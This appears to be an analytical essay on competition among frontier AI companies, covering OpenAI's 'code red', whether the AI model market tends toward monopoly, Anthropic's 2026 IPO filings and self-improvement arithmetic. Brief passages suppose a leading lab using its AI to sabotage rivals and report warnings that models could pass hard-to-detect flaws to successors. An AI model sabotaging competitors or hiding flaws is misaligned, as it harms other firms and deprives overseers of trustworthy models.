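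The name "code red" makes OpenAI's alarm sound more desperate than it was. The company ranked urgency from yellow through orange to red, and it had already declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT's quality, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. In an earlier memo, Altman had warned of "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds". The word "temporary" suggests that he did not expect the company to fail, although he may have chosen it to keep staff from leaving.

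OpenAI still had more users. It reported 800 million a week, compared with Gemini's 650 million a month, and a monthly count is less strict because it includes people who open the app only once or twice. OpenAI's weakness was financial, as it depended heavily on investors' confidence. Goldman reports that it was counting on raising another $100 billion. Search Engine Land reports that, according to its internal forecasts, OpenAI needed about $200 billion in yearly revenue by 2030 to become profitable.

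By the spring of 2026 OpenAI showed some signs of strain. It had missed internal targets for users and revenue, according to Newsbeast, a Greek news site that relayed reports from Axios and the Wall Street Journal. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately doubted whether it could pay for future computing contracts unless revenue grew faster. But the targets were very ambitious, and missing them doesn't mean OpenAI was shrinking. Anthropic, not Google, had overtaken it in revenue from business customers. In late April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which quickly took top places on major benchmarks. The lead in AI models has changed hands often enough that a company could fall behind and recover within five months.

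### Safety testing at OpenAI

Reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI predate its code red. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had squeezed the tests of GPT-4o, released that May, into about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine a model now sometimes had only days. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

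Automation can make testing faster without making it worse, but it does not help much with dangers nobody has thought to test for. Outsiders can't tell from the number of days alone whether the testing got worse.

The dates fit poorly with the idea that fear of falling behind makes a company careless. If OpenAI rushed its tests in 2024, it did so when it had by far the most popular chatbot and Gemini was far behind. Its leaders may have felt threatened even while they were ahead, or they may have been eager to profit from their lead and would have hurried whether or not they thought second place was fatal. The release of GPT-5.2 ten days after Altman's memo does not help decide between these explanations, because OpenAI had already built the model and may have tested it before he wrote the memo.

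The Google case is stronger evidence because Google became less cautious after a threat appeared, whereas the complaints about OpenAI began when it was ahead.

### What losing the lead would have cost

Google's search profits paid for nearly three years of catching up in AI. *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (Axios, 2026) argues that the AI race will go to whoever "can afford to keep the lights on", and that Hassabis understood this when he sold DeepMind to Google. By February 2026, Hassabis was calling the image of Google as a sleeping giant outdated, according to *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Losing the lead in AI was expensive and embarrassing for Google, but its main business kept growing during that period.

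A much-repeated remark suggests that Page, a Google founder, saw it differently. Ground News' *Ultimately, the People Who Benefit Most From the Technological Revolution* quotes him as saying, "I'd rather go bankrupt than lose this race." The quote is hearsay and appears to come from Gavin Baker, an investor, who said on a podcast in 2024 that Page had evidently said something like it inside Google. As far as is known, Page has not confirmed it publicly, so it is weak evidence.

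Even if Page did say it, the remark would not show that he feared for the company's survival, because he would be choosing bankruptcy over second place. That is closer to the founder's mission described earlier, in which winning matters more than the company. It would also show how much of the shareholders' money he was willing to lose, but not that he was willing to skip safety tests.

OpenAI had no search engine to fall back on. If investors had lost confidence, it might have had to shrink, cancel its computing contracts or look for a buyer, and a sale could have ended its independence. So its leaders had better reason than Google's to see losing the lead as a threat to survival. Yet the most serious doubt reported from inside the company came from Friar, who worried about paying for computing power. Slower spending would have helped with that, even if it meant losing some ground to competitors.

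## The market for AI models since 2023: whether the leader keeps the lead

Google took about three years to recover from its alarm of 2022, and OpenAI took about five months to recover from its own. Such recoveries should be rare in a winner-take-all market. But economists have given good reasons to think the market for AI models could become winner-take-all, and there are now three years of figures on models, prices and sales to test those reasons against.

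### How a leader could lock in its position

A frontier AI company spends a great deal on training a model and very little on each answer the model gives. Training costs the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the company with the most customers has the lowest training cost per customer.

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving one customer for a year costs $100. The leader has 10 million customers and a challenger has 2 million. If a model stays useful for four years, training costs each company $250 million a year, which is $25 per customer for the leader and $125 for the challenger. Including the cost of serving, the leader spends $125 a year per customer and the challenger spends $225. If both charge $200 a year, the leader makes $75 per customer and the challenger loses $25.

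Having the leader serve all 12 million customers would be cheaper still, because nobody would have to pay for a second model. A market is a natural monopoly when *C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)*, where *C(Q)* is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*.

In practice, AI companies replace their models much more often than every four years, and they have to pay for training each time.

| How long a model stays useful | Leader's yearly cost per customer | Challenger's yearly cost per customer |
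|---|---|---|
| Four years | $125 | $225 |
| One year | $200 | $600 |
| Six months | $300 | $1,100 |
| Six months, but the challenger can match it for $100 million | $300 | $200 |

When AI models become outdated sooner, size becomes more valuable, because companies have to pay for training more often and a small company has fewer customers to spread the cost over. But the leader also becomes less secure. A railway that has already laid its track can cut fares to the cost of running the trains, and a competitor that still has to lay track can't match them. An AI leader with an outdated model has to pay for a new one, just as its challenger does. If the challenger's new model is better, customers may move to it, which would give the challenger the lower average cost. So a market might have room for only one or two companies at a time and still change leaders often.

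The last row shows how much the leader's advantage depends on the cost of catching up. If a challenger can match the leader's model for a tenth of the cost, the advantage of size disappears.

A data feedback loop would help the leader improve its product. Tejas Narechania, a legal scholar, argues that the first application in a market gets recent data from real customers before any competitor does. That helps only if more data keeps improving the model. The economist Joshua Gans has shown that if the benefits of data diminish quickly enough, the company behind can gain more from new data than the leader. For example, a company with a million conversations may learn much more from the next one than a leader with a billion.

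Customers may also stay with the leader because switching is inconvenient. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, makes this case for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which businesses have built into their compliance rules and the systems they use to test and release software. PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months and argues that switching costs last longer.

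### The forecast of a natural monopoly

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) makes a careful case for concern by comparing AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Those markets often had a first mover, then a rush of competitors and years of heavy losses, until one company or a handful survived and began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra, both economic researchers, think network effects are much weaker in AI. But they find large economies of scale, and of scope, because a company can use the same model to check computer code and plan holidays.

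Korinek and Vipra worried most about the growth of training costs, which had roughly tripled every year. If the whole industry had $40 billion a year left after paying to serve its customers, that would pay for eight companies to train models at $5 billion each, but only two at $15 billion. To keep all eight in business, the market would have to triple as well. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

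Korinek and Vipra's description of the market in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024) changed a great deal in 14 months. In their first draft, from September 2023, they described GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model and expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. In the April 2024 version, they predicted only a "tendency towards concentration". Google had by then caught up with GPT-4 on a widely used test of knowledge and problem solving, scoring 90.0 to OpenAI's 90.1, while the next company scored 81.2. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4, and users who compared answers from the best models preferred OpenAI's to Google's only about 55% of the time.

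However, Korinek and Vipra maintained their warning. The fierce competition in 2024 fit their comparison, because the platforms also competed fiercely before the shake-out.

Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman wanted governments to act before a monopolist became powerful enough to resist. Their proposals included regulating AI companies' prices and building a public alternative. The fullest reply is *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), by the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib. They argue that the literature on concentration, including a 2024 RAND study, is out of date because most of it appeared before cheap Chinese models and before the change in training methods that began in late 2024.

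### What it costs to follow

Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why following the leader is cheap. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Performance also improves slowly as companies add computing power, so a company that spends far less gets a model only somewhat worse. The relationship is a power law, and with an exponent of 0.05, for example, a model trained with a tenth of the computing power has a prediction error only about 12% higher.

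Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was much better than GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million, but GPT-4 was more than a year and a half old by then, which makes the comparison less impressive. DeepSeek's figure also leaves out the cost of its earlier research, though Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure does too.

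At Epoch's rate, six months of progress cuts the cost of a model by only about 40%. The challenger in the example above would then pay $600 million for each model, and its yearly cost per customer would be $700, far above the leader's $300. To reduce that to $200, it would have to learn from the leader's discoveries or settle for a weaker model. Whether a challenger can follow the leader cheaply therefore depends partly on whether customers will accept a slightly worse model.

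Goldstein and Salib also argue that training costs are small compared with the market. They say GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025. But the $1 billion is a guess about one training run, and companies also pay for experiments, failed runs and researchers.

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, gives a broader estimate in *2026* (2026), which puts businesses' spending on using AI at $177 billion a year. The same report estimates spending on model development at $102.5 billion, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. By these estimates, the industry spends 58 cents on developing models for every dollar businesses pay to use AI, which is a very large fixed cost. But businesses' spending rose more than fivefold in a year, outpacing the tripling of training costs that worried Korinek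 and Vipra.

Goldstein and Salib's argument about data is stronger. Companies now improve their models largely by reinforcement learning. They give a model hard problems with answers that are easy to check, let it make many attempts, and strengthen whatever produced the correct ones. This requires good problems and virtual environments for the model to practise in, both built by engineers. Too much training on users' reactions can even do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when such training made a version of ChatGPT too flattering.

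The market record suggests that conversations with customers are not the main source of progress. If they were, ChatGPT should have outpaced all its competitors. In May 2025 Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had only 2% of ChatGPT's traffic, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* (2025), yet Anthropic later overtook OpenAI among business customers. A narrower data loop, in which usage improves the model and attracts more users, could still exist in programming, where Anthropic already had many users and where a record of real work may be more useful than a large number of casual chats.

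### How long a lead lasts

Whether the same company stays ahead is a separate question from whether new companies can join the leading group, and from whether the leader makes most of the profit.

GPT-4 was ahead for about a year after its release in March 2023, and later leads have been shorter. On the LMSYS leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, Anthropic briefly took first place in March 2024 and Google took it that August. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI repeatedly regained first place by releasing an update. As of November 2024, each of the top four companies had released or updated its best model within the previous three months. Goldstein and Salib count four companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, that could each plausibly claim to have had the best model at some point in two or three years. People did most of the research during this period, and leads may last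 longer if AI systems take it over.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to an AFP report in TechCentral.ie. A company in that position can't rely on last year's model for revenue and has to pay the fixed cost again within months, as in the lower rows of the table.

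The figure is weaker evidence about whether customers will leave Anthropic, because most of them had probably just moved from an older Claude model to a newer one, which is easy to do. OpenAI's customers were slower to upgrade. In a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, only 46% of them used its latest models, and many kept older ones that "work well enough", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Anthropic's customers may have upgraded faster partly because of the kind of work they do. Programmers notice a better model quickly, which may not be true of a company that uses AI to sort customer complaints.

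Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 45% in the third. Better models from its competitors may be part of the reason, though no company could have kept growing at 145% a quarter for long. At the slower rate, its revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

### Who sells the most

Estimates of market share vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 technology chiefs at very large companies and found OpenAI ahead. Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, used a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American businesses and found Anthropic ahead. Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) uses payment records from the finance company Ramp, which show what businesses bought but not how much they spent with each supplier.

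| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending on generative AI, end of 2023 (Korinek and Vipra) | 69%, including Microsoft's products | Not listed separately | 7% |
| Businesses' spending on direct access to models, 2025 (Menlo, in 岳) | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| Large companies' expected spending on models, 2026 (Andreessen Horowitz, in The Decoder) | 53% | 18% | 18% |
| Share of businesses that pay for it, mid-2026 (Econ Lab) | 39.5% | 42.4% | Not given |
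| Businesses' spending on direct access to models, September 2026 (Menlo, in 岳) | 31% | 55% | 9% |

OpenAI probably no longer dominates the business market as it did in 2023, despite any advantages it had as the first mover, and Anthropic has probably gained the most. Even Andreessen Horowitz found that OpenAI's share of spending had fallen from 62% in 2024 to about 56%, according to 吉井's *企業のAI利用でAnthropicがOpenAIを急追* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

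But Anthropic's rise is weak evidence that customers switch easily. In a market growing this fast, a company can take the lead by winning most of the new spending, even if no customer leaves a competitor. Many businesses also buy from several suppliers. In less than a year, the share of large companies surveyed that used three or more families of models rose from 68% to 81%. It will be clearer how easily customers switch when growth slows and companies can gain business only by taking it from each other.

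Losing share also does less harm when the market is growing. Google's share fell from 21% to 9% in a year, according to Menlo. If this part of the market grew as fast as business AI spending overall, Google's sales still more than doubled.

Consumers have been more loyal. ChatGPT has been the most popular chatbot since 2022 and had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026. Gemini has gained ground. Claude has become a leading business product without being popular with consumers, and more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business clients, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Inertia probably protects a chatbot with hundreds of millions of regular users better than a model that programmers can replace by changing a setting.

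### Whether new companies can still get in

A newcomer can build a very good model. Musk's xAI had one of the three best-ranked models within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign of how open the market was to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", but few people other than Musk could spend that much.

Companies with less money have mostly competed through open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that these models are only about four months behind closed ones on average, TechCentral.ie reports. They are also much cheaper, with an average price of 13 cents per million tokens (the word fragments in which companies measure AI use), against about 70 cents for closed models, according to Menlo.

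Companies that trail the leader help push prices down. The price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell by 97%, from $17 to 50 cents, between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2026, according to the research company Morningstar. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus model by 20% in September.

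However, cheap models account for a much larger share of use than of spending. Between September 2025 and September 2026, open-weight models rose from 11% to 19% of the tokens used by American businesses, but fell from 6% to 4% of their spending on models. The latest shares are consistent with the difference in price, since at 13 cents for open-weight models and 70 cents for the same number of tokens from other models, 19% of the tokens would account for about 4% of the spending.

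On Vercel, a platform where developers can use models from different companies, open models handled 13% of tokens in April 2026 and more than half in August. Yet Anthropic received 65% of the spending there in July for 30% of the tokens, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026). Customers therefore paid, on average, over four times as much per token for Claude as for the other models, even though they could easily switch.

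Businesses seem to use cheap models for extra or simpler work and pay the leaders for the hardest tasks. In Ramp's data, only 5.8% of the businesses that spent on AI used platforms offering open-weight and other alternative models. Of those businesses, 96% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median AI spending per employee was about 23 times that of the median business, so most of them were probably not trying to save money.

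Goldstein and Salib are right that a good copy soon follows each frontier model, but their argument is weakened because many customers will pay several times as much for a model that is four months ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep changing places in the lead, but Menlo estimates that their combined share of businesses' AI spending rose from 50% in 2025 to 69% in 2026.

Followers also struggle to keep their share of the cheap end of the market. Meta's Llama helped make open-weight models popular, but by September 2026 it received only 7% of American businesses' spending on open-weight models. Chinese models received 89%, most of which went to Kimi, made by the Beijing company Moonshot.

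### Whether the leader makes most of the profit

In a strictly winner-take-all market, the leader should be making a lot of money by now. Anthropic had the largest share of business spending on AI in 2026 by some measures, but it roughly broke even. It reported its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third on revenue of almost $17 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

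Anthropic's third-quarter loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for its donation programme, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Without them, the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. It had also spent $5 billion on computing capacity at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Most of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months is an accounting effect of its rising valuation, which increased what it owed to investors who could convert their loans into shares.

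Size seems to be helping. Computing costs fell from 201% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). One would expect this if a company can spread a large fixed cost over more customers. But the next model costs more than the last, and competition limits prices, so much of the gain goes to customers and to the suppliers of computing power.

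Some of those suppliers look much more like monopolists. An early 2024 estimate put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at 98%. Goldstein and Salib see no monopoly in AI models, but they accept that the markets for chips and cloud computing are much more concentrated.

Investors who valued Anthropic at around $1 trillion expected large profits later, and they could be right. The digital platforms also lost money for years before the survivors became very profitable, so the thin profits of 2026 do not rule out a winner-take-most market, or even a monopoly, in the 2030s. But they do mean that the prize gap between first and second place still consists mainly of expected profits.

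Even apart from network effects, falling behind could still be dangerous because a company's revenue can fall while its spending commitments remain. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 pace. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) point out in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that many of its customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

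For now, Anthropic has enough money that it could probably get through a bad year with an inferior model. At the end of September 2026 it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and owed about $70 billion over the following twelve months under its contracts for computing power and other purchases. Several bad years would be much harder to survive, even in a market with plenty of room for a second or third company, because it would still have to pay for computing power it had ordered when it expected to stay near the front.

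## Anthropic's case that self-improving AI will favour the leader

In a 2023 fundraising deck obtained by the press, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It also thought its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. The forecast suited a young company that needed money, because it gave investors who believed it a reason to invest soon.

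Anthropic gave no reason in the passage that reporters quoted, but the obvious one is recursive self-improvement. If the best model does much of the research for the next one, the company that owns it will probably be the first to have the next one too. Revenue could have a similar effect, since the best model may also earn its owner the most money to spend on a successor.

The models of 2025 and 2026 now exist, and so far the forecast looks wrong. Different companies have kept taking the lead, and open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If any company were already too far ahead to catch, its lead should be growing by now, though Anthropic was predicting what would happen after 2026 and could still turn out to be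 right.

### What Anthropic told investors in 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. It published the prospectus on October 26 and amended it in November.

In the newsletter thezvi's summary, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If that is accurate, Anthropic is close to telling shareholders that second place is fatal. But this is a paraphrase, and the passages that news organisations quote support a weaker claim. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic explained in the draft that new models drive its revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases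 to stay competitive. It also warned that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar limits. Phone makers also need new models to stay competitive, and that doesn't mean only one of them can survive.

Anthropic also warned that the differences between advanced models may narrow, which is nearly the opposite of what it predicted in 2023. Anthropic could fail if self-improvement favours the leader and a rival pulls away, or if models become more alike and customers can get much the same thing elsewhere for less. These can't both happen at the same time, but models could become more alike for a few years and then diverge.

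Neither document is good evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe. The deck was a sales pitch, and a company's lawyers have reason to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, because shareholders will find it harder to sue over a disclosed risk. Long lists of risks are common, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But Anthropic's 93-page list is unusually long. SpaceX's was 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

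According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic told investors in the amended filing that it might soon reach the point at which AI dramatically accelerates its progress, which is a threshold in its safety policy. It had not yet classed any model as past that threshold, and it promised to keep people involved in AI development even if it could automate the work completely. Inc. Russia also reports that Anthropic admitted it had used AI to develop models and had not recognised jumps in their abilities until it finished building them.

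Anthropic links self-improvement to danger as well as to its commercial prospects. It warned that a model could pass on flaws "difficult to detect or remediate" to its successors, CBS News reports. It also warned that using AI in research could improve its models "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as quoted in the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. If Anthropic thinks it must build self-improving AI to survive, it has a commercial reason to accept those dangers.

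### The arithmetic of a four-month lead

A company that stays four months ahead can still become much further ahead in what its AI can do. Suppose "capability" means the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. If the leader is *L* months ahead and capability doubles every *D* months, the leader's model can handle tasks that are

*2^(L/D)*

times as long. With a four-month lead and a doubling every four months, the leader is 2 times ahead. If capability doubles every month, the same four months put it 16 times ahead.

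For example, two companies might both be doubling their capability every four months, with the leader's model able to do two-day tasks and the follower's able to do one-day tasks. The leader then starts using AI to do its research and doubles every month. Four months later, its model can do 32-day tasks. The follower's model can now do two-day tasks, as the leader's could when it sped up. If the follower can speed up in the same way, it will follow the same path four months behind, and the leader will stay 16 times ahead.

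In this example, self-improvement greatly increases the gap in capability but doesn't change the lag. A four-month lag could be decisive in a war or a cyberattack. It matters less in an ordinary market, because a customer whose jobs all take less than two days can buy from either company. The follower also keeps improving its product, so in December it can sell what the leader sold in August, probably at a lower price.

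### What would shorten the lag, and what would make it permanent

The follower does not have to rediscover everything the leader has learned. This table shows how many times ahead the leader would be if the follower could shorten the lag:

| Capability doubles every | Four-month lag | Two-month lag | One-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Two months | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| One month | 16 | 4 | 2 |

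If capability doubles every month but the lag falls to one month, the leader is only twice as capable as its follower, the same as with slow progress and a four-month lag.

A competitor can shorten the leader's lead by studying what a new model does, training its own model on that model's answers, or stealing the model itself. According to CBS News, Anthropic told investors that outsiders might try to get hired under false identities, and that others might press its employees to share secrets.

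Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. If a researcher brings a competitor a method it would have needed three months to find, the competitor's four-month lag shrinks to one month. Anthropic is the best example of researchers taking knowledge with them, since its seven founders left OpenAI and were ahead of it among business customers within about five years. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that all seven are still at Anthropic, and that the company tells investors this is unusual in the industry.

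A shortage of computing power would slow the leader down. AIs could think of experiments much faster than people do, but the company would still need chips to run each experiment and to serve its customers. Suppose AI makes half of the research process ten times faster, while the experiments, which take up the other half, run at the same speed. The whole process then takes 55% of the original time (0.5 + 0.05), so research is less than twice as fast.

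Diminishing returns would also slow self-improvement. Suppose that each time capability doubles, AI makes research *f* times faster, but the next doubling takes *h* times as much work. Each doubling would then take *h/f* times as long as the one before.

- If *f* is 2 and *h* is 1.5, a first doubling of four months is followed by doublings of three months, 2.25 months and so on. In the formula, capability becomes infinite after 16 months, so in practice some other limit would have to intervene.
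- If *f* is 1.5 and *h* is 2, the first doubling takes four months, and the next ones take about five, seven and nine and a half. By then, a company four months behind has a model about three-quarters as capable as the leader's.

The whole case for self-improvement depends on which number is larger, and nobody has measured both of them well.

The lead becomes permanent only if the follower progresses more slowly than the leader did at the same stage. If the leader doubles every month and the follower every six weeks, after a year the leader has doubled twelve times and the follower eight, so the follower is another four months behind and will keep losing time. This could happen if the leader bought most of the available chips, used its AI to sabotage its rivals, or kept its best models to itself so that nobody could learn from them.

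Anthropic would find it hard to keep its models to itself, because it depends on new models for most of its revenue. It does limit access to some of them. In November 2026, it released one version of a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, generally and reserved the other, Claude Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). But if it sold nothing new for a year, it would struggle to pay for the computing power that was supposed to keep it ahead.

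Anthropic also rents much of that computing power from competitors. In its prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic disclosed an agreement to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, up to $120.5 billion by 2029. If Musk were sure that only the leader would survive, he would be foolish to rent chips to a company that might become the leader, though he may need the money or think that he can catch up later. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, but it owns a large stake in the company and would profit if Anthropic won.

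### How much AI is speeding up AI research

In June 2026, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that Claude produced more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). A month earlier, Clark had estimated at least a 60% chance that a model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

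Producing eight times as much code speeds up research by less than eight times, because writing code is only part of research and some of the extra code may be of little value. Suppose writing code used to take 40% of the time needed for an advance and now takes an eighth as long. The advance then takes 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65 of the original time, so research is about one and a half times as fast. Even if Claude wrote all the code instantly, research would be about 1.7 times as fast.

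Anthropic has also published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The index also doesn't measure how quickly the research produces better models. Claude could be leading a quarter of the work because researchers give it the simplest projects.

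The pace of progress matters more than either figure, and Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had not found a sustained doubling of its own pace. This is more believable than the other figures, because a company preparing to sell shares had little reason to understate its progress. It also fits the arithmetic above, in which faster coding makes research less than twice as fast. The warning in the amended filing suggests that Anthropic thought this might soon change.

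This evidence concerns one company's speed, so it doesn't show that self-improvement favours the leader. OpenAI and Google can also use AI to write code. If all three companies become twice as fast, the leader could be half as many months ahead. To support the 2023 forecast, Anthropic would have to show that it gains more from its models than its competitors gain from theirs, and that the difference grows as the models improve.

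### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic has promised to spend a huge amount on computing power, which could be a sign that it believes in a single winner. The press has reported very different totals because they cover different contracts:

- The $417 billion for chips and servers leaves out contracts that Anthropic can cancel or is only planning, which could nearly double the total, according to Yeni Şafak.
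- The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi, counted about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel.
- Reuters found $518 billion over ten years in the draft prospectus. Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of it, or had to pay whether or not it used the capacity, according to 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper that relayed the report. Eighty percent of $518 billion is $414 billion, very close to the $417 billion.
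- Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* added up the contracts with seven named suppliers and got about $637 billion.
- The amendment of November 10 gives $900.9 billion for all purchase commitments and leases, according to Observer. Much of this is for payments that run to 2045.

The last figure is the most complete, and $417 billion is probably closer to what Anthropic would have to pay to withdraw. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) wrongly reports that Anthropic planned to spend the $518 billion in the coming year. In the November amendment, only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027.

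Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. At that pace, the full $900.9 billion equals about 13 years of revenue, and the $417 billion equals about six. These ratios change quickly. At the pace of early 2026, the $417 billion equalled more than twice as many years of revenue.

Anthropic may be spending on chips just to serve the many more customers it expects, so the spending doesn't prove that it believes in a single winner. Usage-based sales brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Anthropic needs more computing power when customers use Claude more. A company that expected several winners in a fast-growing market might have signed many of the same contracts. The filings would be more useful if they separated computing power for customers from computing power for research.

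Anthropic raised much of the money for these contracts by selling shares. It sold them for $83 each, and on November 19 they began trading at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC invested another $26 billion. Several of these companies sell Anthropic chips or computing power.

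At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The larger figure is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors can pay that much without believing that every other AI company will fail.

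On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the goal as making the industry better "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time" (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). This is weak evidence because he was speaking at a public event, but it suggests that he expects the lead to keep changing hands, which is not the view in the 2023 deck.

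### Whether the bet could bankrupt Anthropic

Anthropic is unlikely to run out of money soon. It held $132 billion at the end of September, and the proceeds of the share sales brought that to about $237 billion. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur quoted by Observer, calculated that about 4% more revenue would also have eliminated the company's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026.

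The next few years are harder to judge because Anthropic's bills will rise. It spent about $9.8 billion on computing power in the third quarter, or $39 billion a year, and $71 billion falls due under its commitments over the following twelve months. Its other cash costs were running at roughly $23 billion a year. To cover the commitments and these other costs, it needs about $94 billion in revenue. That is 38% more than its third-quarter pace, but its revenue grew by more than that in the third quarter alone.

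If growth stopped, Anthropic would have to use its savings. The table shows roughly how long $237 billion would last if Anthropic borrowed nothing, cancelled nothing and kept its other costs the same. The payments of $140 billion are hypothetical and show what would happen if the bills doubled.

| Yearly revenue | Yearly payments under commitments | Yearly shortfall | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
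| $68 billion (no growth) | $71 billion | $26 billion | About nine years |
| $34 billion (half) | $71 billion | $60 billion | About four years |
| $68 billion | $140 billion | $95 billion | About two and a half years |
| $34 billion | $140 billion | $129 billion | Less than two years |

Anthropic could therefore survive a long slump if its payments stayed near next year's level, but not if they doubled. Its revenue could fall sharply because many of its large customers have no long-term contract. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic itself warned it might need more financing "sooner than expected". thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

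In an earlier interview with Fortune, Amodei asked whether a company could buy so many data centres that it would "over-leverage" itself, and joked that some of his rivals were trying.

The commitments can also bankrupt a second-placed company that would otherwise have survived. Suppose the company earns $50 billion a year and has $15 billion in costs besides computing power. If it has promised to pay $30 billion a year for computing power, it makes a profit of $5 billion. If it has promised $80 billion because it expected to lead, it loses $45 billion a year and will eventually fail. A company that signs such contracts because it believes only the leader will survive may therefore cause its own failure if it comes second.

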